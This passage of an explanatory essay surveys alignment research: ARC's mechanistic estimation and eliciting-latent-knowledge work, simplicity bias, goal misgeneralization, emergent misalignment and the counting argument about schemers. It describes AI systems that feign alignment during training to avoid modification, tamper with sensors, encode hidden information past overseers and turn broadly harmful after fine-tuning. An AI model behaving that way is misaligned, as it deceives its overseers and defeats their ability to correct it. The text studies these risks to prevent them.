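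ARC's earlier attempts show how a precise statement can fail to capture the intended idea. One version concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could satisfy it without any advice by trying a few random inputs and accepting if the circuit returned 1 each time. Also, some natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute constant functions, so it would not be a coincidence if one always returned 1.

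The final version has exact terms and covers circuits of every size, but it is still hard to refute because it asserts that some V exists, so a refutation has to rule out every possible verifier. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, in which case nobody could prove it from those axioms either. A particular V would be easier to challenge. Someone could publish a long list of random circuits, and finding accepted advice for clearly more than 1% of them would show that this V accepts too much. Showing that it accepts too little would be harder, because the challenger would need a circuit known to have P and an argument that no advice works for it.

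### Random neural networks

Aaronson is skeptical of the conjecture. He describes a neural network version that Paul Christiano at first avoided because random networks are awkward to analyze. A network converts 2n bits into n numbers, and someone who sees its weights must decide whether they are independent random draws from a normal distribution or the network has been built so that every input makes at least one output positive. An input that makes all the outputs negative, which stands for a catastrophe, would rule out the built network. Christiano conjectures that there is also short evidence in the other direction, enough to establish with about 99% confidence that no such input exists.

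Aaronson suspects that when a network satisfies such an unlikely condition, it does so by default for an inscrutable, obfuscated reason. He still likes the question, because either answer would reveal something about how much people can learn from a network's weights.

Aaronson and John Dunbar worked out when the question makes sense, which depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. With some activation functions, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, which makes the two possibilities usually impossible, and occasionally trivial, to tell apart. For random networks exponentially wider than they are deep, Aaronson and Dunbar showed that the outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero over a standard normal distribution. The hyperbolic tangent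 meets this condition because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it meets the condition only if that amount is subtracted. The conjecture remains open.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since organized its work around a claim it can test case by case. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces this claim as the matching sampling principle. The motivating problem is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Detecting it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows about the three events can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

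The principle applies to any architecture M that has parameters θ, receives a context c and an input x, and returns a number. It asserts that M has an estimator G such that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G does the following for every tolerance ε:

- It runs within a constant factor of the time needed to run M 1/ε² times.
- It estimates M's average output over x with a mean squared error, averaged over random contexts, no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples.
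- It is mechanistic.

The context prevents a trick. If G had only one average to estimate, π could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", yet without that condition the principle would be trivially true, because random sampling already meets the conditions on time and error. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose there is an argument that the average output should be 0, but 100 of the 2^n possible inputs are then tested and each gives 1. The mechanistic estimate should be 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1.

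An explanation that nobody can find has no practical use, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version. Under this version, every training algorithm would have a corresponding explaining algorithm that builds π during training and takes at most a constant factor longer. This is still an existence claim, so one failed explaining algorithm would not refute it.

Particular cases are easier to test, because anyone can compare an estimator with sampling using the same amount of compute. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes methods competitive with sampling for several random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* comes closest to real systems, and studies basic layered networks with random weights. Its method calculates summary statistics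 for each layer, such as means and correlations, from those of the layer before. For wide enough networks of a fixed depth, it matches sampling's accuracy in less time, with a speedup proportional to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But the method gets worse with depth and relies on the weights being random, and ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks.

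*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying a network's structure and turning it into advice. It calls continued failure on simple examples a "huge red flag". It also accepts that obfuscation could hide a network's workings from anyone who sees only the finished weights, so ARC plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms.

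Another objection to the agenda is that some of a network's correct predictions have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the training data contained that phrase, and any account of the model's performance has to take this as a brute fact. But a method that allows brute facts might also allow "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and a deceptive model would then pass. The method needs a rule for which facts it can take from the data and which it must explain. This is harder if the model uses outside tools or hires people, because its success then depends on things outside its weights.

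In its account, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds by treating the model and the world differently, because training may have optimized the model to fool its overseers, while nothing has optimized the world to do so. Researchers can therefore use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, as long as they explain the model's own computation mechanistically. The distinction is reasonable, but ARC has spent very little time working out the details. ARC also concedes that nobody has turned a related goal, detecting when a model does well for the wrong reasons, into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

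### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, opened a contest that resembles Naor's public challenge. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its last layer. AIcrowd limits how much arithmetic the program may do and scores its squared error against averages from a very large number of samples. The final ranking uses networks that no contestant has seen. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC writes in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

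Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The organizers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. They made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. Phase 2 offers $100,000 in prizes and accepts submissions until 17 October 2026.

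*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with the help of a language model, partly explains why ARC's approach struggled. On the 32-layer networks, a method that tracked only means and variances or correlations had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Adding third-order statistics brought a 46-fold gain at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32. The survey covers only published methods, so it omits those of the contestants at the top of the leaderboard, who had published nothing.

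Sampling's success in Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's expectation, at least for deep networks. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, because the contestants may have missed a better mechanistic estimator. Changing the networks between phases makes sense in a contest meant to produce new algorithms, but it also makes Phase 2 an easier test for ARC's approach. The organizers can score entries only because enough sampling gives accurate answers for these networks, whereas ARC eventually aims to estimate failures too rare for sampling to find.

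## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and is the intended behavior simple?

The conjecture about honest reporters depends on the premises that training favors simple functions and that the intended function is simpler than the others that fit the data. Experiments on small networks support the first premise fairly well. The second has weaker support, and in several experiments networks learned something other than what their builders wanted, apparently because it was easier to learn.

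### Measures of simplicity

"Simple" can refer to a function's description length, but also to at least two other properties:

- Computation time is the number of steps it takes to work out the function's output.
- Share of parameter space is the probability that a network computes the function when someone sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, at random. A larger share means a simpler function.

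One function can be simpler than another by description length but more complex by computation time. Let A(n) be "yes" if the number of primes below n is odd. Let B(n) look up the last three digits of n in a fixed table of 1,000 random yes/no answers. A can be described in one line, while describing B takes about 1,000 bits. But computing B takes only one lookup however large n is, and no known method computes A anywhere near as quickly for large n.

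Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two functions by simplicity, even if nobody designed either language for that purpose. OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two input bits is 1, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. If the only operation is NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, OR takes three operations and XOR takes four. In arithmetic modulo 2, XOR is x + y, which takes one operation, and OR is x + y + xy, which takes three.

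When a function's simplicity is measured by its share of parameter space, it depends on the network's architecture, much as description length depends on the choice of language. A single artificial neuron outputs 1 if w₁x + w₂y + b is positive and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the neuron computes OR with probability 1/24. No choice of the three numbers makes it compute XOR, although a network with a hidden layer can compute both functions.

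By a standard theorem, a function's description lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. The choice of language therefore matters little when two functions differ enormously in complexity, but it can change which one counts as simpler when the difference is smaller than the length of the translator. Nobody knows how many bits of complexity separate an honest AI system from a dishonest one.

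The number of parameters is a poor measure of simplicity. In the experiments in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Large networks can compute simple functions, so if training favors simplicity, it must favor simple functions rather than small networks.

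### Sampling random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) directly measured the shares of parameter space that different functions occupy. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's parameters the function the network computes with that setting. Their network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes/no output. This gives 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, almost all of which the network could compute.

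They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a formula that gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the r-th most common function 1/r of that. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion samples would almost certainly not contain the same function twice. The probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude if the formula holds for all the functions, but the samples could confirm it only for the most common ones.

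All the frequent functions were simple. Since nobody can compute a true shortest description in general, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 answers as a string and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression that is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. The results agreed with a theoretical bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the function's share of parameter space, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound prevents complex functions from having large shares, but it allows a particular simple function to have a small one. The theory behind it also doesn't prove that networks are biased, only that any bias would take this form. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability, but they differed in which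 regularities they detected.

Networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on small batches of examples, rather than by setting parameters at random until the labels fit. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether the two methods lead to the same functions. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting points, stopped each one once it fit all the training labels, and recorded how often each set of answers on a test set occurred. They then estimated how often random parameters that fit the training labels would give those same answers. The two probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and variants of SGD, on images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar data. The choice of optimizer had a measurable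 but smaller effect.

These results left open whether the preference for simplicity makes networks generalize, because that preference is hard to change in most networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a kind of network in which they could vary the preference by changing the spread of the initial random weights. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made far more errors. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training labels did no better than chance. When the target was very complex, all the networks and this learner did badly.

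Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Complex functions together hold most of the probability unless the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K). It did in the strongly biased networks, so before training their probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity.

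The preference for simplicity could also be too strong. The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. Anyone who wants a network to learn a particular behavior therefore has reason to ask how simple that behavior is compared with the alternatives.

The experiments were also limited in scale. The networks either took seven-bit inputs or sorted examples from small data sets into two classes, and none was a large language model. In the experiments on images and text, a "function" was a list of answers on a test set, so two networks that agreed on the test set counted as the same function even if they would disagree on unfamiliar inputs, which matter most for alignment.

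### Networks that learn the wrong goal

The best-known example of a network learning the wrong function comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its builders rewarded.

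*CoinRun* (2023), a replication, suggests that the agent had little tendency to seek the coin. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that chose at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the entire difference.

In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. It could have learned "go right, then look for the coin near the end", which would have earned the same reward in training. "Get the coin" therefore seems to be harder to learn than "go right" but easier than most alternatives that also fit the varied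 levels.

Variety helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the top-right corner, then varied its position within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this no longer worked perfectly in training.

In another maze, the training target was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to favor color over shape. "Yellow" and "line" are about equally easy to describe in English, so description length in English does not predict this preference. The experimenters inferred from the agent's behavior which goal was easier to learn. That is a reasonable explanation after the fact, but if "simple" means whatever training selects,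 the claim that training favors simplicity is true by definition and predicts nothing. A useful test needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which function training selects.

### Emergent misalignment

Studies of language models have come closer to such a test. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad code, can make it harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller data set. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

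In a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo asked why models don't learn only the narrow task. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviors. General misalignment still appeared when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

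To get a narrowly harmful model, they had to add a penalty for any change in the model's answers outside medicine. This produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They could then compare it with the generally harmful model in three ways:

- They rescaled each model's fine-tuning changes to a range of sizes and measured how well it fit the medical data. The general solution fit better, and usually needed a smaller change to do so.
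- They added random noise to the changes. The narrow solution deteriorated faster.
- They removed the penalty from the narrow model and continued training. It became generally misaligned.

These tests measure simplicity relative to what the model has already learned. The size of the change indicates how far training must move the parameters. Resistance to noise is a local version of share of parameter space, because a more resistant solution has more nearby parameter settings that behave almost the same way. By both measures, "be harmful" was simpler than "be harmful about medicine". It is also shorter to describe in English, because the narrow rule adds a condition.

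However, the general solution also fit the training data better, so inductive bias alone doesn't explain why training found it. In a discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model fit worse because it must first recognize that a question is medical, and rare failures add heavily to the training loss. The loss on each token, a short piece of text, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A model that always gives the expected token a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the rest has a higher average probability but a worse loss, 0.83. Another participant doubted this explanation, since language models are very good at recognizing medical questions.

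Later work also found the general solution hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions to one narrow task. They found no strong runs that fit the training data equally well and were better aligned overall. A model's internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning also predicted how misaligned its answers to them would be afterward, which suggests that earlier training largely determines where the misalignment spreads.

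The size of the effect is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data. The length of the responses largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score the same outputs, and describes the cause of the broad generalization as still contested.

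The result could be good or bad for alignment. A pretrained model may also have a simple, broad representation of good behavior, in which case a modest number of good examples might be enough to select it. Turner and Soligo compared only harmful solutions, so their measurements don't show whether models have such a representation.

### The counting argument

More variety in training can rule out goals such as "go right", but some wrong goals might survive any amount of it. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considers models that fully understand what their trainers want. One model behaves well because it shares the trainers' goal. Another, which researchers call a schemer, has a different goal and behaves well only so that training won't change it before it can act freely. The two behave identically in training, so inductive bias determines which one training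 produces.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an argument that the bias favors schemers. On this argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training is a good way to pursue nearly all of them. There are therefore more kinds of schemer than non-schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which people should take the possibility seriously because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, unless they have a reason to think training avoids it. He estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained with the methods standard in 2023, would be a schemer.

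Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so around 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to most other problems. Yet trained networks do generalize. Networks can also learn functions that generalize badly, since other researchers deliberately trained image classifiers that fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new images, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of network reached 98.5% with ordinary training.

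Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of functions of a given kind does not determine how likely training is to find one. Inferring the probability from the count requires treating every possibility as equally likely, and the answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that could vary while everything else stays the same. In their view, a goal is a description of a pattern in behavior, so there may be no list of goals to count. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

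Defenders of the counting argument answer that one should count programs or parameter settings, not functions. Suppose programs are 20 bits long and ignore any bits they don't need. A function that needs 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 programs compute it, while only 2^5 = 32 programs compute a function that needs 15 bits. Counting programs therefore favors simple functions automatically, which fits the observation that networks generalize.

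This version is consistent with the addition example, but it no longer shows that schemers are likely just because they are numerous. If every kind of schemer needed ten more bits than the intended model, it would take 1,024 kinds to equal the intended model's weight. Some defenders think that schemers need fewer bits. A commenter on the essay argued that "the goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to come next in memory. Another commenter replied that counting seems to add nothing once simplicity sets the weights, and pointed to CoinRun, where relocating a few coins was enough to teach the intended goal. Defenders answer that the CoinRun agents were incapable of scheming, and that relocated coins would give a capable schemer one more reason to collect coins during training.

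The outcome here also depends on the choice of measure. A schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes more computation than honesty, so computation time counts against it even if description length does not. Belrose and Pope add that trained networks tend to favor functions whose outputs change little under slight changes to their inputs, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically at a subtle sign that it can escape. If SGD behaves like random sampling, share of parameter space would be more relevant than any of these measures. But measuring it would require a precise criterion for which functions count as scheming and a way to estimate tiny probabilities in networks far larger than the seven-bit ones.

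Even that measurement might not settle the matter, because the outcome of training could depend on the route it takes. Hubinger noted that researchers who repeatedly fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on the same data got models that performed equally well on some tests and very differently on others. He leaned slightly toward thinking the route matters little, partly because of the 2020 comparison between SGD and random sampling. That comparison covered networks that sort inputs into two classes, where scheming was not a possible result.

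## Is an honest reporter simpler than a simulator of human beliefs?

Arguments about scheming compare kinds of model that nobody has defined precisely. A more precise comparison is possible in eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it has worked out but its users cannot see. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that fit the same training data, one honest and one that simulates human beliefs, in enough detail to ask which has the shorter description. They found conceivable cases in which the honest reporter's description is longer, although it seems shorter at first.

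### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is the imaginary building where the AI system guards the diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, and people cannot understand most of the ways to combine them. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of this footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage the model rates highly.

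Because the search selects for footage that looks good, it may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them. They would rather get information about the tampering from the predictor, which must take it into account somehow if it predicts the footage correctly. The reporter is a second output that answers questions and shares the predictor's internal computation.

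To specify what an honest reporter would do, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, together with the probabilities for each dependence. Inference means calculating how likely each value of the unknown variables is, given known ones such as the footage. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

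The direct translator computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it searches the points for it and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and does inference in the human net, so it arrives at whatever a person would believe.

### Why better labels are not enough

The two reporters agree on every scene that people label correctly, so they have the same training loss if the labels contain no mistakes. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it repeats them. For example, if 3 of 10,000 scenes fool the labellers, the translator disagrees with 3 labels and a perfect simulator disagrees with none.

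Training on harder scenes does not rule out a simulator of human beliefs. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the result. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these scenes wrong, because the observer might not think of the trick. But a better simulator could check for every trick a person might think of. It would fit the operator's labels and still miss an attack that exploits physics no human knows.

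AI assistants could teach people more physics so that they could label more scenes. However, gradient descent may discover facts with less computation than it takes to explain them to people. A simulator of the best-informed humans would then fit every label they could feasibly produce but still miss some facts the predictor has learned. Something other than the labels therefore has to favor the translator.

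### The simplicity conjecture

The simplicity conjecture is that honesty is simple in terms of description length, meaning that the translator is shorter than the simulator. If so, a penalty on length will make training choose the translator. The argument is that a simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate to one another, while a translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor's net.

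Let t(P) be the length of the translator for a predictor P, and let c be the length of the simulator. The simulator consists of the human net, a procedure for inference in it and a way to extract the footage. Its length depends on the human net and not on how the predictor represents the world, so c is a constant. The conjecture is then

t(P) < c for every predictor P.

It would even allow for some labelling errors. Suppose that training minimizes the share of labels a reporter gets wrong plus a penalty of λ for each bit of its description. If the labellers are wrong in a share e of the scenes, the translator has a total of e + λt(P), and a perfect simulator has λc. Training prefers the translator when

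e < λ(c − t(P)).

Christiano and colleagues think there are promising ways to keep e small. For instance, people could count an answer as wrong only when they are confident that another answer is better, and an AI system could point out how they might be mistaken. They are more concerned about t(P), because there is no obvious limit to how long the translator can become. As the predictor's net grows and its variables become less like human concepts, each concept may take more bits to define. The counterexample is a predictor for which

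t(P) > c.

The order can flip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 500 concepts, c is 1,000,000 bits and λ is one billionth.

| What the predictor's variables describe | Bits to define one concept | t(P) | Labelling errors the translator can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 200 | 100,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
| Molecules | 1,000 | 500,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Physical fields | 5,000 | 2,500,000 | None; the simulator is preferred even with perfect labels |

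One response is to train a separate reporter for each question. A translator that only has to locate diamonds would need 5,000 bits in the last row, while a simulator might still need most of the human net. The translator would then be simpler again, unless a single concept takes more than a million bits to define, which nothing in the argument rules out.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic, so they work out a more definite case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. The humans explain changes in these counts in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. A translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion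 to the size of the objects. A simulator must store only how the objects behave, which they assume grows more slowly. If so, the simulator is shorter once the objects are large enough.

The simulator might also be much shorter than c. A predictor that forecasts footage of people needs a good model of human behavior, and a simulator could reuse that model instead of containing its own. If reusing it took 50,000 bits in the invented example, the simulator would be shorter in every row of the table. Christiano and colleagues focus on simulators that contain their own human model, because these could arise with any predictor, even if reuse were prevented.

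### Penalties on computation

Penalizing computation time instead of length may also favor honesty when the predictor is small, because the simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, while the translator may only have to look up a few values. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, looking up an answer could mean combining a great many of them. If inference in the human net is easy enough to do exactly, the time it takes doesn't depend on the predictor's size, so the simulator is again favored when the predictor is large enough.

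Exact inference is hard in general. Recovering a message from its encrypted form, for example, would take a prohibitive amount of computation. A simulator therefore has to approximate, and its answers improve as it uses more computation. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may increase as predictors grow.

Christiano and colleagues found this the most promising of the penalties they analyzed in detail, because they could not rule out a training set that would give the translator a decisive advantage. The questions in that set would have to be hard for a simulator but not for a translator, and encryption might make them hard for both. Translation would also have to save more time than any other shortcut available to the simulator.

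A related penalty could count all the computation behind the values a reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation. This may favor the translator, because the predictor computes the footage last and the simulator needs all of it. Suppose a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a fake screen that tears much later. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether viewers will see the tear.

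This fails when what people will believe is settled before what is true. A careful thief might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not take it. The quickest reporter answers "safe" once it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It finishes before the translator, and it is wrong if the thief succeeds.

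### Penalties on how a reporter fits the predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. The simulator uses only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors would therefore seem to disfavor the simulator.

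But a simulator can store a description of the real predictor and give nonsensical answers when connected to any other. Storing the description might make the simulator longer than the translator, unless the predictor has a short description. A predictor that applies a few physical laws to a vast number of atoms is enormous but has a short description. The simulator may even need to store only the predictor's size. The algorithm proposed by Christiano and colleagues penalizes a reporter based on how much smaller a predictor could be and still work with it, so a simulator avoids this penalty if it gives nonsensical answers for every predictor smaller than the real one.

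A reporter's answers across many inputs can also reveal that it is simulating people. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and a certain pattern of actions looks harmless but helps the system tamper with the camera. When the pattern occurs, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defense 1%, while people would give each of them 1%. By the predictor's estimate, the diamond will therefore look safe about half the time. Whenever it does, people would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations and would hardly ever suspect both.

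The simulator therefore gives tampering a probability of about 25%, a safe diamond about 25%, and both less than 1%. If the two were independent, both would occur about 6% of the time. The translator gives tampering 49%, a safe diamond 1%, and both about 0.5%, as expected if the two are independent. Training could penalize the simulator's strange negative correlation.

A more elaborate simulator could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to remove them. It would have to find where human expectations are wrong, and running a huge predictor many times to do this would take a lot of computation. But a model of the world only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, running the double-sized model many times can still take less computation than translation.

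Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks would determine the truth without inductive bias. They do not consider this argument conclusive, and they think adding consistency checks makes a penalty on computation time more plausible.

They were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's internal structure reflects how the world works, whereas the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. But they could not say exactly what a "reason" is or how training should use one. Paul Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

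### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose training strategies. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals.

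Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a thief raises a screen showing a film of the untouched room. Raising it takes one second the first time and half as long each time after that, until the tenth time, when the screen goes up entirely between two frames of the video. The translator gives nearly the same account of the ninth and tenth thefts, while the simulator reports the first nine thefts and then abruptly switches to reporting that the diamond is safe.

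Training could penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. But a small change in that state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, for instance, inserting the word "not" reverses a belief, so an honest reporter's answer has to change completely.

Many contestants proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI model. The second model might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, which should be easier if the answers describe what is really happening. However, a dishonest reporter could encode the same information, for example in its choice of words. Restricting the reporter to a few permitted answers and requiring them to be consistent would eliminate the simplest codes.

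The reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open. For example, it could invent events on the dark side of the moon, since they don't affect anything else it has to describe. People can exclude clearly irrelevant questions, but they cannot exclude the question of whether someone has tampered with the camera, which the footage may also leave open.

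Other winners proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. If the first reporter is an honest translator for a very simple predictor, each later reporter might need only a small update to remain honest. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that systems honest early in training will stay honest because dishonesty would require a larger change.

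The strategy fails if a predictor acquires an entirely new way of making predictions. The predictor might give the new method little weight at first, but an honest reporter would immediately need a complete dictionary for it. With the numbers from the table, that dictionary could take 2.5 million bits, while a simulator for the new method would take one million. Training might then produce a reporter that is honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitates what people would say about the rest.

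### What a counterexample proves

ARC's method is a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be logically consistent and physically possible. The breaker must also argue that the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong and that the AI system understands the question and knows the answer is wrong.

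Under these rules, one conceivable predictor with t(P) > c is enough to reject the simplicity penalty. The counterexample does not show that any real network is such a predictor, because it does not address how long the translator would be for networks that training actually produces.

There may be a limit to how complex honest translation can be. If a predictor represents only the facts it uses to make good predictions, translating them might take at most as much computation as the predictor uses, plus an amount that depends on the human model. But the translator could still be more complex than the simulator, because the predictor can be far larger than the human model.

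One objection is that the method sets too strict a standard, since many learning methods work well in practice even though every one would fail in some conceivable world. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that training on easy questions alone would produce an honest reporter. But they reply that an approach that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterward, without clear warning and without leaving enough time to develop another. They also argue that the worst case may be easier to study, because researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and can consider failures that present models are too weak to show.

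These are good reasons to look for a strategy with no counterexample, but they don't show that the rejected strategies would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues would still use several of them if they had to manage a powerful system at short notice. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter detected tampering.

### The wrong dictionary

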